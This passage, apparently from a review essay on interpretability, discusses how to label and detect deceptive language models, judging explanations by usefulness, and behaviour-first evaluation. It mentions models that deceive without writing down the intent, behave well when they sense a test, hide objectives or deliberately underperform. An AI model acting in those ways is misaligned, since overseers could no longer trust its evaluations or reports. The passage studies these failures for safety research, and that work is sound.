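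Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could label a transcript as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes an intention to deceive. This is sound for today's clear cases, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector that recognised only written intentions would get a perfect score. Lindsey's findings about Mythos 5.2 make this limitation more serious. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would have to check that the model holds it, which becomes harder if they also train the model to hide it.

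Smith and colleagues take a practical view of belief, on which a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Anyone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often guess the third. A dog that wants food and believes there is some on the table will probably go to the table. One can usually guess what an animal wants, but a language model's beliefs and desires may both be unknown. A model that gives a wrong answer may believe the answer and want to help, or know better and want to mislead. Researchers have to vary the situation until these two explanations would lead to different behaviour.

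This method depends on a standard of correctness, because it involves working out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Arghal and colleagues used the same kind of standard when they judged a model's moves against its own inaccurate map. Explaining a model's behavior by its beliefs therefore requires at least a minimal normative account, but not a view of what the model ought to want.

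A deception detector trained on simple lies might well work on strategic ones, and Smith and colleagues don't predict that such detectors will fail. But a developer deciding whether to delay a release because of an alarm would want evidence that the detector works on strategic lies, and getting that evidence requires labelled examples.

### Usefulness as a rival standard

Many researchers would rather judge an explanation by what it allows people to do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues say their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well.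 The team chooses problems that suit its skills and judges progress by measurable results. According to Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Orgad and colleagues (2026) also want criteria based on actionability and note that few findings in the field have led to concrete improvements.

Aghzal and colleagues' own study shows both the appeal and the limits of this standard. They examined Qwen2.5-7B as it used live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, and any action not on the list counted as an error. Under this exact definition, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were errors.

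A simple classifier that read the model's activity before it began to write predicted these errors with a score of 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. Steering the model along the direction the classifier found corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, steering would reduce the number of errors in 1,000 actions from 326 to about 96. Yet Aghzal and colleagues don't think they have explained the errors. The best of their interventions on particular attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of them, and steering became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

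Judged by usefulness, the steering direction is a good result for one prompt format. Measuring its usefulness required a definition of error, which further supports the weak claim. Nobody had to argue that an agent should choose from the list, because the reason is obvious. But the definition is only partial, since clicking the wrong link counts as valid if the link is on the page. A steering method could therefore score well even if the agent doesn't find the car the user wanted.

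Defenders of ambitious reverse engineering would see the sensitivity to format as typical. Leo Gao, for example, regards finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour as a long-term bet, because he expects deeper understanding to carry over when models change. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, just as Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world.

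The pragmatists can reply that partial methods are already useful, as in the audit of Sonnet 4.5, and that measurable tasks show when a tool doesn't work. The audit benchmarks support the second point, since without them one might have assumed that an investigator who saw relevant features would find the right answer. But they also show that a measurable task can mislead. Tools that helped to find planted behaviours gave no advantage on Karvonen's natural ones, so a team that had tested only on planted behaviours would have wrongly concluded that the tools helped with natural ones too.

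Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six research orientations, and say it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Anthropic has also become more pragmatic. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that its interpretability team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

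Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the change is weak evidence that full reverse engineering can't succeed. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Predicting where training will generalise poorly requires the kind of general knowledge that the ambitious programme was meant to provide, though perhaps not a description of every circuit.

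### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think much of this research starts at the wrong level by looking for internal patterns that correspond to beliefs, desires or intentions. They consider these methods too fragile to answer the question. They would begin with demanding tests of behaviour across many realistic contexts and use mechanistic tools as part of that work. On this view, a "deception feature" means little until someone has shown the model behaves deceptively in a range of situations.

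This fits with Smith and colleagues' account of belief, which also rests on predicting behaviour. Karvonen's experiment gives it some support, since a transcript alone was as useful there as one with readings of the model's activity. It also helps with the problem in the maze study, where channels that tracked the cheese might have seemed to prove that cheese was the agent's only goal.

The main objection is that a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues cite deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a failure that standard behavioural safeguards don't reliably prevent. Audits also provide some evidence. In Marks's exercise, the team that could only talk to the model failed to find its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another exercise, behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify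 models that were deliberately underperforming.

Friedman and Duede can accept much of this, since they don't want to abandon mechanistic tools. Their demand for realistic contexts even suggests a remedy, which is to observe the model when it doesn't think it is being tested. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers tried to create that condition by changing the model's internal activity, but still had to judge its behaviour by the same kind of test.
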